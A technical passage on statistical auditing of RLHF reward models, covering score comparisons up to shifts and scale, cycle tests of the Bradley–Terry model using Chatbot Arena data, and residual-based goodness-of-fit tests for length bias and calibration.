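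Let aᵢ be the centred scores from one model and bᵢ those from the other, for all responses to all prompts. If the use tolerates positive scaling, the auditor fits a single factor k that makes Σ(aᵢ − kbᵢ)² as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

k = Σaᵢbᵢ / Σbᵢ².

Substituting this back leaves a remainder of (1 − ρ²)Σaᵢ², where

ρ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² Σbᵢ²)

is the correlation of the centred scores. The share of variation that shifts and one scale can't explain is therefore 1 − ρ². Squaring hides the sign, so the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2) is the safer summary. If k comes out negative, the models mostly disagree about which responses are better, and no positive scaling will help.

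In the following made-up example, each of two prompts has three responses.

| Model | Scores, prompt 1 | Scores, prompt 2 | Correlation with the first model, raw | Best k | Distance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second model | 14, 12, 10 | −1, −3, −5 | −0.76 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third model | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.71 |

The raw correlations are misleading for the other two models. The second model differs from the first only by per-prompt shifts and a factor of two, but the correlation makes it look like the opposite. The third reverses every one of the first model's preferences on the second prompt, even though the two look similar.

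The auditor should choose the steps according to how the reward model will be used. For KL-regularized fine-tuning with β fixed, the auditor should compare the centred scores with k = 1. If the developers can change β, k shows how much they need to change it. With k = 0.5, they would have to double β to get the same policy from the second model as from the first. For best-of-n selection, the auditor should compare only the order of responses within each prompt. For group-standardized training, the auditor should fit a separate k for each prompt. If the developers apply one threshold across all prompts, centring would remove the differences between prompts that affect which responses pass.

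Separate fits are also useful for KL-regularized fine-tuning. If k is 2 for some prompts and 0.5 for others, retuning β won't make the two reward models equivalent.

The distance depends on which responses the auditor samples. Responses from the language model before training are easy to collect, but as with random coverage in the maze, a flaw that earns high reward only in unusual responses will hardly show up. Adding the responses that each reward model scores highest in best-of-n selection, and some from a partly trained policy, would bring the sample closer to the responses that optimization will produce.

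## Testing whether any single score can explain the comparisons

The distances in the previous section compare one reward with another. An auditor who has only raters' choices can still test whether any assignment of scores could have produced those choices. If none could, the Bradley–Terry assumption is wrong, and the auditor can show this without knowing the intended reward.

### Log-odds around a cycle

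Write ℓ(A, B) for the log-odds that raters pick response A over response B, so that ℓ(B, A) = −ℓ(A, B). Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these is a difference between two scores, and the scores cancel around a cycle:

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

Xing shows that the converse also holds. If the compared pairs connect all the responses, some set of scores fits the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. We can build these scores by giving one response a score of zero and using the log-odds of each pair to get from one score to the next. Two routes to the same response form a cycle, so they lead to the same score only if the cycle sum is zero.

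Only a set of independent cycles needs checking, because the other cycle sums follow from theirs. With m responses and p compared pairs, there are p − m + 1 independent cycles. If all pairs are compared, three responses give one independent cycle and four responses give three.

Per-prompt shifts don't affect the log-odds, and a common scale multiplies them all by the same number, so a cycle sum of zero stays zero. A nonzero cycle sum therefore can't come from the choice of units or zero points. But a sum of zero doesn't show that the scores are right, because a bias that adds a fixed amount to each response's score, such as the preference for B's format in the earlier example, also leaves the sum at zero.

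### Splitting the log-odds into scores and cycles

An auditor also needs to know how large an inconsistency is. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, measure it by finding the scores that come closest to the observed preferences. Applied to log-odds, their method minimizes

Σ w(i, j) [ℓ(i, j) − (r_i − r_j)]²,

where w(i, j) is the share of comparisons between responses i and j. The differences r_i − r_j are the score part of the log-odds, and what remains is the cyclic component. At the minimum, the weighted remainders for each response sum to zero, so they favour no response overall and only circulate. The squared sizes of the two parts add up to that of the original log-odds, which lets the auditor state the cyclic component as a share of the total.

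Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic component into inconsistency within triangles and inconsistency that appears only around longer loops. If most of the inconsistency lies within triangles, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable, but the coarse order can still be sound. In their example, people may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group.

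Xing proves that when the log-odds are small, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit recovers almost exactly the score part and discards the rest. The resulting ranking can be wrong, as in the last row of the opening section's table, where the raters' attention varied between pairs. In the general form of that example, raters compare each pair equally often, and the log-odds are ε for A over B, 5ε for B over C and ε for A over C, where ε is small and positive (0.1 in the table). The cycle sum is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, which the cyclic component spreads evenly over the three pairs because their weights are equal.

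| Pair | Observed log-odds | Score part | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | ε | −2ε/3 | 5ε/3 |
| B over C | 5ε | 10ε/3 | 5ε/3 |
| C over A | −ε | −8ε/3 | 5ε/3 |

If C's score is zero, A gets 8ε/3 and B gets 10ε/3. The fit ranks B first, although majorities prefer A to both B and C, because a Bradley–Terry fit matches each response's total number of wins. With ε = 0.1 and 100 votes per pair, A wins about 105 votes and B about 110, because B's margin over C is large. Xing reports that the reversal persists at ε = 0.4, where the approximation no longer applies.

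The winner also depends on how often the developers chose to compare each pair. Repeating the calculation with the same preferences but unequal weights shows that A comes first if raters compare A and B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

Xing also calculates how much predictive accuracy the best scores lose. Near even odds, an error of d in the log-odds raises the average log loss by about d²/8, so the total increase is about one eighth of the weighted average of the squared cyclic component. In the example with ε = 0.1, the best scores put the wrong response first but add only about 0.0035 to a loss of about 0.68. An auditor who watches only the loss would hardly notice the misfit.

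Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the Bradley–Terry fit reverses a bias in the labels. Two of four responses agree with a user's false belief and two correct it. Across pairs with one response of each kind, the log-odds of preferring the agreeing response average 0.316, but the fit scores the agreeing responses 0.066 lower on average than the corrections. The preferences contain a strong cycle. An agreeing response b beats a correction d 98% of the time, d beats the other correction c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time.

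They also give a condition that rules out such a reversal. Suppose the true and fitted probabilities for all these mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ and differ by e on average. If the average log-odds exceeds e/[δ(1 − δ)], the fitted scores must favour agreement. For example, with probabilities between 20% and 80% and an average error of two percentage points, an average log-odds above 0.125 is enough.

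### Telling cycles from noise

Chance alone produces some cyclic component, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Xing's procedure estimates how much to expect:

1. For each pair, estimate the win probability as (wins + ½)/(votes + 1), which avoids infinite log-odds, and compute the cyclic share.
2. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to the same votes.
3. Simulate new votes from the fitted model, with the same number of votes for each pair, and compute the cyclic share again.
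4. Repeat the simulation a few thousand times. The p-value is the fraction of simulations with a cyclic share at least as large as the observed one.

Xing applied it to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. The items are whole language models rather than individual responses. After Xing dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, the data had 32 models, 74 pairs, 15,001 votes and 43 independent cycles. The cyclic share was 4.2% (p = 0.008). The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and 5% of them exceeded 3.5%.

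The misfit is small. After a rough correction for noise, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison. By the one-eighth rule, this corresponds to a typical cyclic component of about 0.085 in log-odds, or two percentage points in a win rate near 50%. No single triangle stood out, so the evidence for misfit comes from the overall excess.

The result also depends on how the auditor treats ties, which made up 31% of the votes. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each side, the p-value rose to 0.06, and the excess was no longer significant once sparsely compared pairs were also included. Half wins pull log-odds toward zero. If raters prefer A in 60% of decisive votes but call 40% of comparisons a tie, A's win rate becomes 56% and its log-odds fall from 0.41 to 0.24. The log-odds of a pair with few ties shrink much less, so half wins can create cycles as well as hide them.

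*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes two models that treat ties as a separate outcome. In Davidson's model, the decisive votes still follow Bradley–Terry, so dropping ties does not distort their log-odds. In Rao and Kupper's model, raters call a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold, and dropping ties does distort the remaining log-odds. For example, suppose three items have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the threshold is set so that a third of comparisons between equally scored items are ties. The decisive votes then have a cycle sum of 0.10 instead of 0, even though a single score per item explains all the comparisons. An auditor should therefore run the test with more than one treatment of ties.

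Averaging over prompts can also produce cycles. In a made-up example, three language models score (2, 1, 0) on one third of prompts, (0, 2, 1) on another third and (1, 0, 2) on the rest. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly for every prompt, but in the pooled votes the first model beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each 53% of the time. Xing acknowledges that the Arena cycles could come from averaging over prompts or voters rather than from varying attention.

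### Raters separate near-copies more sharply

An overall test doesn't show which comparisons break the rule. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes to test whether Bradley–Terry fails for closely related models. They multiplied the score difference by a factor k that depends on how the two models are related, with k = 1 for unrelated models. A separate k for every pair could fit any log-odds with the same sign as the score difference, so they assigned the relations from public information before looking at the votes.

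| Relation between the two models | k, ties dropped (95% interval) | k, ties as a separate outcome | k, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.13 | 1.06 |

Multiplying the odds by 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. In one case, based on the two models' results against the same other models, Llama 3 70B should win 60.3% of its direct comparisons with Llama 3 8B, but it won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes.

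Bakshi and colleagues also checked the result without fitting any scores. They compared the direct log-odds for each pair with the log-odds implied by opponents that both models had faced, which amounts to measuring cycle sums. For unrelated models, the direct log-odds were 0.99 times the implied ones on average. The ratio was 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for other models from one lab. In a release from the following year, which had fewer votes, these ratios were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17.

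This is stronger evidence than an overall excess of cycles, because votes that aren't independent can also produce an excess. If a few visitors cast many of the votes, for instance, win rates scatter more than they do in the simulation. In the larger log, the scatter was 1.71 times what independent votes would give, and the effect remained highly significant after Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the extra scatter. Xing's simulation doesn't correct for it, so its p-value may be too low.

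One explanation is shared noise. Suppose a rater's impression of each answer is its score plus a random error. Two near-copies share many quirks, so their errors are correlated and partly cancel in the comparison. The rater then judges them on the few details that differ, and the better one wins more often. Under this reading, a factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 if the errors for unrelated models are uncorrelated. Answer similarity also predicts the effect. In the newer release, each standard deviation of similarity in wording multiplied the log-odds by 1.12, while similarity of meaning mattered less.

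The pattern is evidence against Xing's explanation of the Arena cycles. If raters pay less attention to differences that are hard to see, votes between near-copies should be closer to even than their scores predict, but they are further from even. The factors stay above 1 even when ties count as half wins. This check matters because inattentive raters may call ties, and near-copies do tie more often (44% of votes for versions of one model, against 35% for unrelated models). Xing's formula can still fit the data by giving near-copies a higher β, but the votes contradict the idea that a low β explains hard comparisons in general.

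### Luce's axiom and menus of three

Luce's choice axiom, proposed in 1959, requires the odds of choosing one option over another to be the same whatever other options are available. For pairs, it implies that the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, which is equivalent to the cycle criterion. In a classic counterexample, a traveller is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and the bus company then adds an identical blue bus. Under the axiom, the car's share must fall from a half to a third. In reality, the blue bus would take its passengers from the red one.

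The nested logit model allows for this by grouping similar options into nests, each with a number λ between 0 and 1. When the menu has only two options, both from the same nest, the log-odds are the score difference divided by λ. The factor k is therefore 1/λ, and 1.37 corresponds to a λ of 0.73. When the menu has a third option, the model predicts that a near-copy takes votes mostly from the option it resembles.

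Arena shows only two answers at a time, so Bakshi and colleagues tested this prediction with language models as judges. Eight models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four judges chose among two or three answers. They measured the odds of choosing an outsider T over an answer S₁, first when the third answer came from a relative of S₁'s model and then when it came from an unrelated model of similar strength. Under Luce's axiom, the odds should be the same in both cases. The log-odds were 0.10 higher on average with the relative's answer included (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), which is consistent with the relative taking votes mostly from S₁.

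Comparing odds within each prompt gave an average shift of only 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09), and the shift was clear for just two of the four judges. Part of the pooled effect probably arises because related models do well and badly on the same prompts. In human ratings of answers shown together, the shift was clear for only one pair of related models.

### From models to single responses

The Arena results concern one score per language model, averaged over prompts and voters, whereas a reward model scores each response separately. Cycles that come from averaging over prompts aren't evidence against a reward model, and the weak effect within prompts suggests that averaging contributes. Bakshi and colleagues also sorted prompts into 20 topics and gave each language model a separate score per topic. The effect remained, but each topic score still averages over varied prompts.

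They leave open whether reward models inherit the problem. In human comparisons of summaries, pairs written by the same model had a k of 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24), but the effect did not appear in the training split alone. If a dataset contains only such pairs, a shared factor just sets a common scale. This suggests that the danger lies in datasets that mix near-copies with very different responses, because the fit then has to compromise between two scales. That would matter for KL-regularized fine-tuning.

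The ranking itself is less affected. On the Arena leaderboard, correcting for related models moved no model by more than three places, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. On held-out votes, though, the uncorrected scores predicted log-odds between related models that were about 9% too close to even. If a lab wants to know whether its new version beats the old one, Bakshi and colleagues estimate that 260 direct votes would give the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Votes against other models would leave an error of 2.5 points however many the lab collected.

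### When no formula for choices fits

A nonzero cycle sum may only mean that the formula linking scores to choices is wrong. Suppose three responses score 2, 1 and 0, and the choice probabilities follow the normal curve instead of the logistic one. The log-odds are then 1.67 for each neighbouring pair and 3.76 for the first response over the third. The cycle sum is −0.42, even though one score per response explains all the choice probabilities. Ruling out scores in general requires a stricter test.

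Strong stochastic transitivity provides a test of whether a single score can explain the comparisons. If the choice probability rises with the score difference, whatever the exact curve, then raters who pick A over B and B over C at least half the time must pick A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. Xing's example violates this condition. With ε = 0.1, A beats B and B beats C 62% of the time, but A beats C only 52% of the time.

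| Requirement | What a violation rules out | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds sum to zero around every cycle | Scores under the Bradley–Terry formula | Choices that follow the normal curve |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Scores under any formula based on their difference | Xing's A, B and C |
| No cycle of majorities | Any ranking that agrees with every majority | Shapira and colleagues' b, d and c |

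The first violation alone can be harmless for best-of-n selection, because the fitted order may still be right. But if the majority preferences reflect what the designers want, a cycle among them cannot be harmless, because any score must put some pair in the wrong order.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether the choices of seven open-weight language models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Each model compared all pairs of 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers repeated every comparison with four wordings and both item orders.

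The test measured how far the choices for each triple of items fell short of the requirement, then compared the average shortfall with simulations in which choices depended on a single score through any increasing curve. The observed shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all combinations of model and task. It remained significant in every combination when the wording and order were held fixed, so changes in the prompt don't explain it.

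Their proposed explanation is that a model's answers come from several consistent orderings, with one drawn at random each time. A mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models generally predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single one, with the largest gains on the half-lives and the moral dilemmas. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, ranked Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. In human answers to the moral dilemmas, an ordering that favors children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of choices, and one that favors people of high status accounted for 26%.

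Chawla and colleagues note that correlated noise could produce the same violations as raters who hold different orderings, and their data can't separate the two explanations. If raters hold different orderings, developers have to decide whose preferences the reward should express, but if the noise is correlated, they need a better model of how raters choose.

### How much data the tests need

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, work out the smallest departure from Bradley–Terry that any test can reliably detect. Suppose raters compare n items in all possible pairs, k times each. The detectable departure, measured roughly as the typical error in a pair's win probability, shrinks in proportion to

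1/√(nk).

Quadrupling either the number of items, n, or the number of comparisons per pair halves the smallest departure a test can detect. This result is minimax, meaning that it concerns the departures hardest to detect. Departures of order 1/√n can make a Bradley–Terry ranking differ from a ranking by average win rate, so with few comparisons per pair, a test may only just detect a misfit that changes the ranking.

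The guarantee requires at least two comparisons per pair, and the test statistic skips any pair that raters compared only once. To see why, suppose each pair's true win probability is randomly either 10 percentage points above or 10 below its Bradley–Terry value. A single vote on each pair then has the Bradley–Terry probability on average, so the votes look the same as if the model were true. A second vote helps because two votes on the same pair agree more often than the model predicts. No test can check the model on pairs that raters never compared.

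Makur and Singh treat "i against j" and "j against i" as separate comparisons, as with home and away matches. A tendency to favour the response shown first would therefore make the data fail their test. An auditor who wants to test for cycles alone should show each pair in both orders equally often and combine the results.

Testing Luce's axiom for larger menus is harder. According to Makur and Singh, Seshadri and Ugander derived lower bounds on the data required, and these bounds scale the same way for pairs. Bakshi and colleagues cite the same work as showing that a general test needs very large samples. One difficulty is that the number of menus roughly doubles with each added option, and ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more.

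### What reward datasets lack, and what to collect

The Arena tests worked because the same few dozen models were compared repeatedly. In a typical reward dataset, each prompt has its own responses. If a prompt has two responses and one label, there can be no cycle, so some scores will fit whichever response is preferred. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because comparisons never link responses to different prompts. A larger n makes leaderboards testable, but prompts with only two or three responses lack that advantage.

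Extracting pairs from a ranking doesn't solve the problem. A rater who orders four responses from best to worst produces six pairs, but a single ranking can never contain a cycle, whatever the raters prefer as a group. The simulation also assumes that votes are independent, and these six pairs are not.

A rough calculation shows how many votes a direct test needs. Near even odds, log-odds estimated from v votes have a standard error of about 2/√v, so their sum around a triangle has a standard error of about 3.5/√v. The auditor needs about 380 votes on each of the three pairs to detect a cycle sum of 0.5, the size in Xing's example with ε = 0.1, with 80% power at the 5% level. If 100 prompts each have a cycle sum of this size, with unknown signs, about 20 votes per pair, or 6,000 in total, are enough to show that cycles exist somewhere among them.

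Testing a pattern chosen in advance needs much less data. Suppose every prompt has a long, a medium and a short answer, and a different rater judges each pair. Two outcomes are cyclic: long beats medium, medium beats short and short beats long, or the reverse of all three. The cycle criterion implies that under Bradley–Terry these two outcomes are equally likely for every prompt, whatever the scores. The auditor can count them over all prompts and check whether the split is even. This test needs only one vote per pair, and differences between prompts can't cause a false alarm, although differences between raters still can. If every prompt has a cycle sum of 0.5 in the same direction and preferences are nearly even, about 500 prompts and 1,500 votes would be enough.

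These calculations suggest setting aside part of the labelling budget for a separate audit sample:

- Each prompt should have at least three responses, with votes on every pair and not just on neighbours in some ranking.
- Different raters should judge the pairs, and the dataset should keep rater identities so that the auditor can resample whole raters instead of single votes.
- Raters should be able to call a tie, and the dataset should record ties separately, along with the order in which the responses appeared.
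- Some pairs should be near-copies, such as two samples from the same language model, and others should differ widely in style or content, with the categories fixed before the votes come in.

When a language model does the rating, an auditor can easily collect dozens of votes per pair. The auditor can use these votes to test whether the model's choices fit a single score, but not whether people's choices would.

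## Looking for patterns in held-out prediction errors

The cycle tests in the previous section need several responses to each prompt and votes on every pair, which most reward datasets lack. A different check needs only one label per pair. The auditor collects comparisons held out of training and looks for anything that predicts the reward model's errors. If the model's probabilities are right, nothing known before the vote can predict those errors.

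### Residuals and the calibration slope

The residual of a comparison is the outcome minus the predicted probability. Let w be 1 if the rater picks the first response and 0 otherwise, and let Δ = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) be the score gap. Then

residual = w − σ(Δ).

A per-prompt shift adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels in Δ and can't affect any residual, but scaling the scores does change the residuals. If the scores are 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the rater picks the first response, and the residual is 0.27 if the rater does. Doubling the scores raises the prediction to 88% and lowers the residual to 0.12. A reward model can therefore have large, systematic residuals just because its scores are on the wrong scale. Developers can often undo a scaling shared by all prompts by retuning β, so the auditor should remove it before looking for other patterns.

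This gives a method with two steps:

1. Find the number a for which the probabilities σ(aΔ) fit the held-out picks best. This is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means that the model's predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they are too close to 50%.
2. Recompute the residuals with σ(aΔ) and test whether any known property of the pair still predicts them.

At the best value of a, the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero, which means that

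Σ Δᵢ [wᵢ − σ(aΔᵢ)] = 0.

The new residuals therefore have no linear trend left in the score gap. Whatever pattern remains is not a matter of one common scale.

Which response counts as "first" must not depend on the outcome. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) stores every comparison with the preferred item second, so all its labels are 1 and a plot of predictions against outcomes covers only half of the probability range. An intercept fitted to such data would reflect only the storage rule. The auditor can randomize the order within each pair or put the response the model scores higher first. Any feature the auditor tests must also change sign when the two responses are swapped, as the length of the first minus the length of the second does.

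### A length error behind perfect calibration

In a made-up example, a reward model gives its favourite a 70% chance in each of 2,000 held-out pairs.

| The model's favourite is | Pairs | Predicted agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer answer | 1,000 | 700 | 600 |
| The shorter answer | 1,000 | 700 | 800 |
| Either | 2,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

Overall calibration is perfect and a slope fitted on its own is exactly 1, but the predictions are off by 10 percentage points in each group. The standard error of the agreement rate in a group of 1,000 is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 points, so each gap is about 6.9 standard errors.

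To measure the fault, the auditor fits a slope and a length term together:

log-odds of picking the favourite = aΔ + bL,

where L is 1 if the favourite is longer and −1 if it is shorter. A prediction of 70% corresponds to a Δ of 0.847, and the observed rates of 60% and 80% correspond to log-odds of 0.405 and 1.386. This gives 0.847a + b = 0.405 and 0.847a − b = 1.386, so a = 1.06 and b = −0.49. The negative length term means that the model over-credits length. (The slope is no longer exactly 1 because the average of two log-odds differs from the log-odds of the average.)

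The correction reverses the order of any pair in which the longer answer leads by less than 0.49/1.06, or 0.46 points. Rescaling can't do that, so the error matters even for best-of-n selection.

A second model's 70% and 90% predictions come true 80% and 97.3% of the time, whether the favourite is longer or shorter. The observed log-odds, 1.39 and 3.58, are both about 1.64 times the predicted ones. The fit gives a slope of 1.64 and a length term of 0, so relative to the raters' choices this model is wrong only in scale. This error doesn't affect best-of-n selection, and for KL-regularized fine-tuning the developers can correct it by dividing β by 1.64. However, the second model's overall calibration is clearly worse than the first's, so an auditor who looked only at overall calibration would reject the second model and keep the first.

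Published calibration checks often report only an overall figure. *WildReward* (2026), for example, fits a slope and an intercept to score gaps on half of a benchmark. On the other half, it finds that confidence and accuracy differ by less than 3 percentage points on average. That is a good result, but the first model above would have an even smaller average difference.

### Length and formatting in real reward models

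Surface features are an obvious place to start because a program can count them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. One of the benchmarks used in *BiasReducer* (2026) also covers qualities that are harder to count, such as assertiveness, appeals to authority and sycophancy.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between reward and response length for the reward model AllenAI-Llama-8B on RewardBench 2. A correction for length bias raised the correlation to 0.44. In two other cases, where the correlation started at 0.27 and 0.30, the correction made no significant difference. So a correction for length bias can fail to reduce the bias, or even increase it, on data unlike the data used to fit it.

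These raw correlations aren't necessarily errors, though. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that some users ask for them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that a method that estimates a smooth length trend and subtracts it from the scores assumes that the true reward doesn't depend on length. A residual test doesn't need this assumption, because it checks whether the model rewards length more than the raters do.

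A residual test has to include pairs that the longer answer won as well as pairs that it lost. *BiasReducer* includes a test set built from Chatbot Arena votes, covering cases where longer or more heavily formatted answers conflict with human preferences. Such a set can show how a model handles these cases, but it can't show that the model over-credits length. Suppose raters pick the longer answer in 70% of some group of pairs, and the model correctly predicts 70%. If the auditor keeps only the pairs in which the shorter answer won, the model gets every one of them wrong, even though its predictions were right for the whole group.

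An auditor who tests 20 irrelevant features one by one at a 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm. A fault may also involve a combination of features that nobody thought to test, such as length in answers about programming. Statisticians have developed tests that search for such patterns automatically.

### From fixed groups to learned ones

The classical approach is Pearson's chi-squared test. It sorts observations into groups and compares each group's total residual with what chance would produce:

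T = Σ over groups of (sum of residuals)² / (sum of p(1 − p)),

where p is the predicted probability. Grouping the length example by whether the favourite is longer gives 100²/210 + 100²/210, or about 95. For two groups, chance alone exceeds 6.0 only 5% of the time.

Choosing the groups is difficult. The original test uses one group for each combination of features, so with a continuous feature such as length, nearly every observation has its own group. Ebrahim (2026) explains in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* that the chi-squared approximation then becomes unreliable. As a result, the test can reject too often or too rarely. The popular Hosmer–Lemeshow test groups observations by predicted probability instead. But every prediction in the length example is 70%, so this grouping can't separate pairs with longer favourites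 from pairs with shorter ones. After comparing about 30 tests, Ebrahim recommends using several good ones and inspecting the calibration plot. In this example, the plot would help only if the auditor drew it separately for the two kinds of pair.

Newer methods search one part of the data for patterns in the errors, then test those patterns on another part. The auditor can search as widely as they like, because chance patterns in the first part are unlikely to recur in the second.

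Zhang, Ding and Yang (2019), in *Is a Classification Procedure Good Enough?*, introduced one called BAGofT (binary adaptive goodness-of-fit test). It fits the classifier on the training part, then fits a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on the same part to predict the classifier's residuals. The forest can use features the classifier wasn't given. BAGofT groups observations with similar predicted residuals, so that overestimates and underestimates don't cancel, and computes T for these groups on the other part.

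In simulations with logistic models that lacked a variable, a square or an interaction, BAGofT detected the fault more often than three other tests. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from seven summary measures of micro-RNA. The other tests gave p-values between 0.17 and 0.42, while BAGofT's was practically zero. The forest identified a measure that the model didn't include. After the researchers added it, BAGofT no longer rejected the model.

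Accuracy is no substitute for a goodness-of-fit test such as BAGofT. In a comparison of neural networks for lung scans, a network with one hidden neuron was 71% accurate and one with seven was 72% accurate, but BAGofT rejected only the smaller network.

BAGofT tests a learning procedure, because it trains a new classifier for each split. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on 50%, 75% and 90% of the data. If the test rejects only at the smaller sizes, the procedure probably just needs more data. If it rejects at all three, the procedure is missing something. For a reward model, this would help separate estimation error from misspecification, but it takes several training runs.

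An auditor with one finished reward model could skip the retraining and use held-out comparisons for both parts, but the test then can't show whether more training data would have fixed the problem. Looking for the groups in the reward model's own training data would be a mistake, because an overfitted model's residuals can show no pattern there.

### Testing a finished model

*Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for a model that is already trained. The null hypothesis is that predictions are within a chosen tolerance, such as 2.5 percentage points, for every subgroup.

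The auditor uses one part of the data to train a range of models to predict the residuals. For each model, the auditor then sorts the remaining observations by the size of their predicted residual, largest first, and keeps a running total of predicted residual times observed residual. With a nonzero tolerance, observed residuals are measured from the edge of the tolerance band. If the predictions are badly off for some subgroup, the total climbs as that subgroup's observations are added, then levels off or falls. The test statistic is the highest value any model's total reaches. To find the threshold, the auditor simulates outcomes from the predicted probabilities, shifted to the edge of the band, and repeats the calculation.

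Suppose 2,000 new pairs follow the pattern of the length example and the tolerance is zero. The predicted residuals are −0.1 for longer favourites and 0.1 for shorter ones, and the observed residuals sum to −100 and 100. The total is then (−0.1 × −100) + (0.1 × 100) = 20. Simulated totals would exceed 3.4 only 5% of the time.

In simulations, this test was consistently more powerful than the four alternatives, which included a version of BAGofT. The type of residual model also mattered. Random forests were good at finding the faults of a logistic regression but poor at finding those of another random forest, which had already extracted most of what decision trees can find. Kernel logistic regression, which works quite differently, was better at finding a random forest's faults. By analogy, an auditor of a neural reward model should probably not rely on neural networks alone to predict its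 residuals.

Feng and colleagues then audited a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within a year. With samples of up to 8,000 patients, their test's rejection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods. The model underestimated the risk for patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%. Neither condition alone defined the group, so checking one feature at a time could easily have missed it.

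*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (Chen and Lei, 2026) compares real outcomes with artificial ones. For a reward model, the auditor would copy each held-out pair and draw an artificial pick from the model's probabilities. The auditor would then train a second classifier, the distinguisher, on one part of the data to tell real picks from artificial ones. On the other part, the auditor would match every real comparison with every artificial one and measure how often the distinguisher gives the artificial one the higher probability of being artificial. If the reward model's probabilities are right, this should happen about 50% of the time.

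In the length example, even the best possible distinguisher would reach only 56%. The fault is easy to detect with 2,000 pairs, but most individual picks look the same with or without it. A share close to 50% therefore doesn't show that the fault is small.

The method also gives a lower confidence limit for how far the share exceeds 50%, so the auditor doesn't have to set a tolerance in advance. Chen and Lei tried it on two classifiers of handwritten digits, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another. Both were 95% accurate. The limit for the forest was 12 percentage points, so its probabilities were clearly wrong. The limit for XGBoost was only 1.4 points, but this is weaker evidence that its probabilities were close to right, since a poor distinguisher also produces a low limit. Because the method handles more than two outcomes, it could treat ties as a separate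 outcome if the reward model predicts them.

### Kernel tests

Econometricians call the requirement that the average residual is zero for every kind of observation a conditional moment restriction. It holds exactly when the residual times f(features) averages to zero for every function f. No one can check all these functions one by one, but Muandet, Jitkrittum and Kübler (2020), in *Kernel Conditional Moment Test via Maximum Moment Restriction*, show that a kernel checks a very large class of them at once. A kernel k(i, j) measures how similar observations i and j are. The largest violation in the class, squared, is simply

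M² = average of eᵢ eⱼ k(i, j) over all pairs of different observations,

where eᵢ is the residual of observation i. If similar observations tend to have errors of the same sign, M² is positive. In the length example, let k be 1 for two comparisons from the same group and 0 otherwise. The product of two residuals averages 0.01 within a group, and about half of all pairs fall in the same group, so M² is about 0.005. With correct predictions it would be zero on average.

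This test doesn't need its own training split, only a model estimated on separate data. With a suitable kernel, its power to detect any fixed pattern in the features approaches 1 as the data grow. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 observations, it tended to detect small faults more often than two older tests. For text, what the test can detect depends heavily on the kernel's inputs, so a kernel that compares only topics can't reveal an error about length.

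*SPARK* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses a similar statistic to test learning procedures. Liu and colleagues train the model on one part of the data, compute residuals on the other, and adjust the kernel by subtracting average similarities to the training observations. They flip the signs of the residuals at random to see what chance would produce. On ratings of 4,898 white wines, a random forest had the lowest prediction error of six methods. Yet SPARK rejected it (median p-value 0.04) when training used 75% of the data, and did not reject XGBoost or a support vector machine. They suggest that the forest predicts well where data are dense but is biased where they are sparse. This could be a serious problem for a reward model, because optimization may well push a language model toward unusual responses.

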